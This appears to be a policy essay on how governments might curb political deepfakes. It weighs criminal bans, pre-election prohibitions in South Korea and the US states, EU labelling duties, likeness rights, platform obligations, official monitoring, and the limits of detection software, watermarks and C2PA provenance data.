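The difficulty of telling deepfakes from genuine footage is a good argument against requiring platforms to remove every political deepfake automatically, because they would remove genuine footage too. It is a weaker argument against a criminal offence. A court can hear from the politician, examine the defendant's computer and compare the clip with original footage, and it acquits if it remains in doubt. Parliament has also avoided this problem before, in the offence of sharing intimate images. That offence covers pictures that show "or appear to show" a person, so prosecutors need not prove that anyone used AI. An election offence could similarly depend on whether the candidate ever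 said the words.

Under Full Fact's own, more modest proposal, campaigners who manipulate a political figure's voice or image would have to state who is promoting the material, on whose behalf, and that they have digitally altered it. Those who failed to do so would face civil penalties. This would suit the attack advertisements that American parties publish openly, since their sponsors can be identified, but it would do little about deepfakes posted from anonymous, disposable accounts.

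Satire complicates these rules. In November 2025 Robert Jenrick, then the Conservatives' justice spokesman, shared an AI video of his opposite number, David Lammy, dressed as a clown in the House of Commons. Hardly anyone could have taken it for real, but a ban on all AI video of politicians would cover it unless the ban were limited to fakes that a reasonable viewer would believe.

### Bans before an election

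South Korea has one of the strictest bans. Since January 2024 its election law has prohibited campaigning with realistic AI-made video, images or sound during the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. Labelling the material as AI-made is no defence during that period. The ban covers even a candidate's own avatar, such as the one Yoon Suk-yeol used in his successful 2022 presidential campaign. Officials don't have to decide whether a video is fair, a job that Australia's electoral commissioner dreaded, but the law also bans some harmless campaigning.

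The Korean authorities found 388 violations in 2024. That figure is evidence of monitoring, but it doesn't show how many more violations there would have been without the law.

At least 28 US states had laws on political deepfakes by late 2025, and most of these laws require disclosure rather than banning deepfakes. Texas passed a ban in 2019 that makes it a crime to create a deepfake video and publish it within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. A short window restricts less speech, and it fits the experiments in which the damage to a politician mostly faded within a week. However, many of the deepfake advertisements against the Texas Democrat James Talarico appeared months before the window for the November 2026 election opened.

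California's 2024 law covered deceptive election material for a longer period, 120 days before a vote, and allowed people who received the material to sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an imitation of her voice, challenged the law in court and won. The law allowed satire with a label, but the label's text had to be at least as large as any other text in the video. On Kohls's video, such a label would have filled the screen.

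A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. American courts let the government restrict speech based on its content only if the aim is compelling and no less restrictive method would work. Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose risks, but he thought rebuttals and existing remedies, such as defamation suits, would restrict speech less.

That reasoning is persuasive in September but much less so on the night before the vote, when a candidate has no time to rebut anything. But California's law relied on lawsuits, which would also have come too late. Punishment after the event can only deter. In November 2010, a British court annulled Phil Woolas's election to the Commons under section 106 because of false statements in his campaign leaflets. The ruling came six months after the vote, even though everybody knew whose leaflets they were.

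The American ruling has no force elsewhere, and the European Convention on Human Rights allows proportionate limits on free expression. A narrow ban could therefore survive a legal challenge in Britain. Australian senators had asked their government to review a ban during election periods, but in April 2026 the government promised only to consider further changes to electoral law.

### Duties to label

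Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark their systems' output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Offenders risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

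These duties apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to give companies with generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable mark. Nobody has had time to measure the duties' effect on an election.

The duty to disclose does not apply to someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A party or an advertising agency must label its deepfakes, but a hobbyist who posts one may not have to, depending on what counts as personal use.

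The Act partly meets the Council of Europe's request for compulsory watermarking, but it puts the duty on AI makers rather than social networks. It does not make debunking compulsory. Australia's senators asked for voluntary codes first and mandatory ones later, but the government did not commit to mandatory codes in its April reply.

If viewers get used to seeing labels on AI content, they may also assume that anything without one is genuine. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found something similar with written news in *The Implied Truth Effect*. When no headlines carried warnings, participants would have considered sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those but rose to 36.2% for the false headlines without a warning.

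The experiment tested headlines with warnings that they were false, so it didn't measure the effect of AI labels on deepfakes. But the danger should be greatest when labelling is patchy, and so far it has been. In a test published in October 2025, the news site Indicator put up 516 posts of AI-made images and videos on major platforms, which correctly labelled about 30% of them. A viewer who assumed that unlabelled posts were real would have been fooled by most of the fakes.

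### Rights over a face or voice

A bill that Denmark's government put forward in 2025 would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice without permission. The right would be part of copyright law and last for 50 years after the person's death. Parody and satire would be exempt. The advantage is that a politician would need to prove only that the imitation was realistic and published without permission, not that it damaged a reputation or swayed voters.

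Ireland may use the criminal law instead. In June 2026 a member of parliament from Fianna Fáil, a governing party, introduced a bill to outlaw the malicious use of people's identity through AI, The Irish Times (2026) reported. Requiring malice would protect people who act carelessly or as a joke, but prosecutors would also have to prove it.

Neither approach covers fakes of people who don't exist. PoliticsHome reported that Reform UK's website for Hamble Valley, in southern England, came down after critics accused it of presenting AI-generated people as supporters. If the accusation was right, the site misled voters about the party's popularity without using a real person's likeness.

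The best evidence on whether laws about images protect politicians concerns sexual deepfakes. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) examined whether sexual deepfakes depicted, or were associated with, any of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments across the European Union. It found such deepfakes for 138 women and nine men. About one in 14 of the women was affected, and after adjustment for age, prominence, political leaning and other factors, women were 33 times as likely to be affected as men.

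Members in countries with specific deepfake laws were no less exposed. Shultz attributes this to weak enforcement rather than bad laws, but the comparison doesn't establish which is the cause. Some countries may have legislated because they had a worse problem, and many of the images may be older than the laws. Italy, for example, created its offence only in October 2025.

The way these laws work gives some support to Shultz's explanation. In Italy the authorities act only if the victim complains, and the offence applies to the person who spreads the image, not the tool that made it. Shultz also found pages that show members' biographies and ordinary photographs beside links to apps that generate nudes. Someone can go from an official portrait to a sexual deepfake in a few clicks, and nobody can complain until the image has been made and found. The duty on developers that Britain's Joint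 Committee on Human Rights recommended would apply earlier, but the government has not replied to the recommendation.

### Duties on platforms

A platform can remove a deepfake within minutes, even if its creator is anonymous or lives abroad. The United States now requires platforms to remove sexual images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. That deadline helps victims who have spent months asking for removal, but it would be far too slow for a deepfake about voting.

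The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks that their services pose to elections and take reasonable steps to reduce them. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The Act lets them choose most of those steps. In Ireland's presidential election, where these rules applied, platforms acted on 13 of the 26 AI-made items that O'Brien and Culloty's monitors reported.

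California's requirement that large platforms block election deepfakes also failed, but for a different reason from its ban. Mendez ruled in August 2025 that the requirement conflicted with the federal law protecting websites from liability for what their users post.

Platforms in Britain have no comparable election duty. Darlington told PoliticsHome that politicians were in a "weird grey area", since the Electoral Commission had little remit online and the Online Safety Act did not cover elections. Ofcom, which enforces that Act, was therefore focusing on other priorities. Freeman was shocked that Meta did not consider the deepfake video of him defecting a breach of its rules. He doubted that another law would help if regulators could not enforce it, and suggested using AI to find deepfakes.

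Deepfakes can still appear in search results after the site that hosted them is taken down. More than a month after the authorities seized a website that hosted many sexual deepfakes, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google. The links no longer led to the images, but a search for a politician's name could still connect her with them. A duty that applied only to the hosting site would leave those results in place.

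### Official monitoring

Britain's Electoral Commission ran its own deepfake detection pilot for the May 2026 elections with help from a Home Office technology unit, according to Eichler (2026), in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*. A human analyst reviewed every suspected deepfake before the Commission took any action.

Ball reports that the commission is developing a system to warn candidates within three hours of a significant deepfake appearing on social media. That should help candidates issue a denial while people are still sharing the fake. It would not have solved the main problem in Ireland, where the false withdrawal video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours, although the election authority said it caught the video within minutes.

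The British commission can only ask a platform to remove content. It wants a legal power to require removal, according to a summary by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), a university project. This power would be the most useful addition for the last day of a campaign, but it would also let a public body silence political speech within hours, when a mistake would be hard to correct before people voted. Limiting the power to false information about how to vote and recordings that the person depicted says are fake would reduce that danger, though a politician could still deny a genuine recording. A judge could review each order afterwards.

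The commission is also looking for more than fakes. Ball reports that its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, said it had found signs of "algorithmic bias" in at least one British election, meaning interference that would probably require a social media company to be involved. A deepfake detector would miss this if the posts the company promoted were genuine.

The government's larger project is aimed at foreign states. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the United Nations that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile disinformation. According to Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, the centre might bring together work now spread across several departments. This would address a common complaint about divided responsibility, since PoliticsHome counted five departments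 responsible for elections, misinformation and AI.

Two months later the centre still had no defined remit, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026), which compares it with the French agency Viginum and Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency. The French experience suggests that such a body can expose a foreign network but may not stop it. Viginum exposed the Russian network Portal Kombat and gave journalists and other governments findings to check, but the network went on publishing.

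Exposure may still be the best option, because a British court has little hope of punishing an official in Moscow. Wheatley points out in *How to protect UK general elections from AI generated disinformation* that international law has no specific rule against election interference. The general rule against intervening in another state's affairs traditionally covers only coercion, and it is debatable whether tricking voters counts. Governments can use sanctions instead. Martin reports that in 2026 Britain and the EU sanctioned Russian hackers and propagandists, including a media outlet that had allegedly meddled in Moldovan and Armenian elections.

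The new centre could also lose public support before it achieves anything. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, asks whether it can survive accusations of censorship, and recalls that the US Department of Homeland Security tried something very similar in 2022 and "miserably failed". Limiting the centre's remit to foreign states would make the accusation easier to answer, but it would exclude many of the known forgers. An American consultant arranged the New Hampshire calls, and domestic parties make most of the open deepfake advertisements. Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but argues that Britain must also make better use of its existing resources.

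### Detection software

To build a detector, developers collect genuine and fake recordings and train a model to distinguish them. The model may learn to detect blurred edges around a swapped face, lips that don't match the sound, or faint patterns in the pixels that people can't see. The software usually scores a series of frames or short stretches of sound from a new clip, then combines the scores. The operator then chooses a threshold, as the police do with facial recognition.

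Detectors work best on fakes like the ones in their training data. A new generator may leave different traces, and a platform that compresses a video on upload can erase faint ones. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on recordings and images that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of performance, the leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in older tests. Commercial detectors generally did better but were less accurate than human forensic analysts. Most of the general-purpose chatbots in the tests that Ahmed describes could not recognise AI-made media.

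Even if detection software wrongly flagged only 1% of genuine posts, it would produce about 30,000 false alarms in a search the size of the commission's, which covered three million posts. The pilot flagged only 147, so it presumably narrowed the search in other ways, such as by looking for candidates' names. Analysts can check 147 posts in a few days, and more quickly if a candidate has already complained about one.

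Global Government Forum's *UK government launches deepfake detection initiative as ‘urgent national priority’* (2026) reports that the British government announced plans in February 2026 to work with technology companies and academics on a framework for detecting harmful deepfakes. Testing detection products against the same recent fakes would at least help election officials choose which ones to buy. The tests would need regular updates, because a detector that did well in February might not detect fakes made by a generator released in November.

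### Watermarks

A watermark makes detection easier because the generator adds it while producing the image or sound, by making tiny changes that follow a secret pattern. People don't notice the changes, but software that has the pattern can check whether it appears more often than chance would explain. The pattern runs through the whole file, so a good watermark can survive ordinary compression, resizing and some cropping.

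Watermarks can also be removed deliberately. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, attacked several image watermarks without access to the secret patterns or the detectors. After the attack, even the most robust watermark was detected only 43% of the time. Ordinary users won't do this by accident when they share a picture, but a foreign intelligence service could do it.

Someone who runs an open model at home can often switch off its watermark, and each company's detector may recognise only that company's products. The lack of a watermark is therefore no evidence that a video is real. The Tech Council of Australia warned senators that a watermark could also lead people to mistake a real video for a fake. If a forger copies a watermark onto genuine footage, the politician in it has an excuse to call it fake.

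Watermarks are therefore useful against careless people, who probably make up a large share of those who spread AI content, but they are a poor defence against the covert operations that worried the committees most.

### Provenance data

Provenance data takes the opposite approach and helps honest people to prove that a recording is genuine. The main standard, C2PA, has the backing of large technology and media companies. It works in several steps:

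1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret digital key, and attaches them to the file.
4. An editor who later crops the picture can add a new signed record that refers to the old one.
5. The viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures. If they don't match, somebody has changed the file without recording it.

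The signature shows who vouches for the file and whether it has changed since it was signed, but not whether its content is true, because a camera that signs its footage can film a fake playing on a screen.

Provenance data is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms discard it on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-made video with provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to click on the description to see the notice. A California law passed that month requires large platforms, from January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find and bans them from knowingly removing it.

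Parliaments could benefit sooner than most institutions, because they control their own cameras and could digitally sign every recording before publishing it. Journalists could then check a suspicious clip of a minister's speech without relying on a deepfake detector, and ministers would find it harder to deny words they had said.
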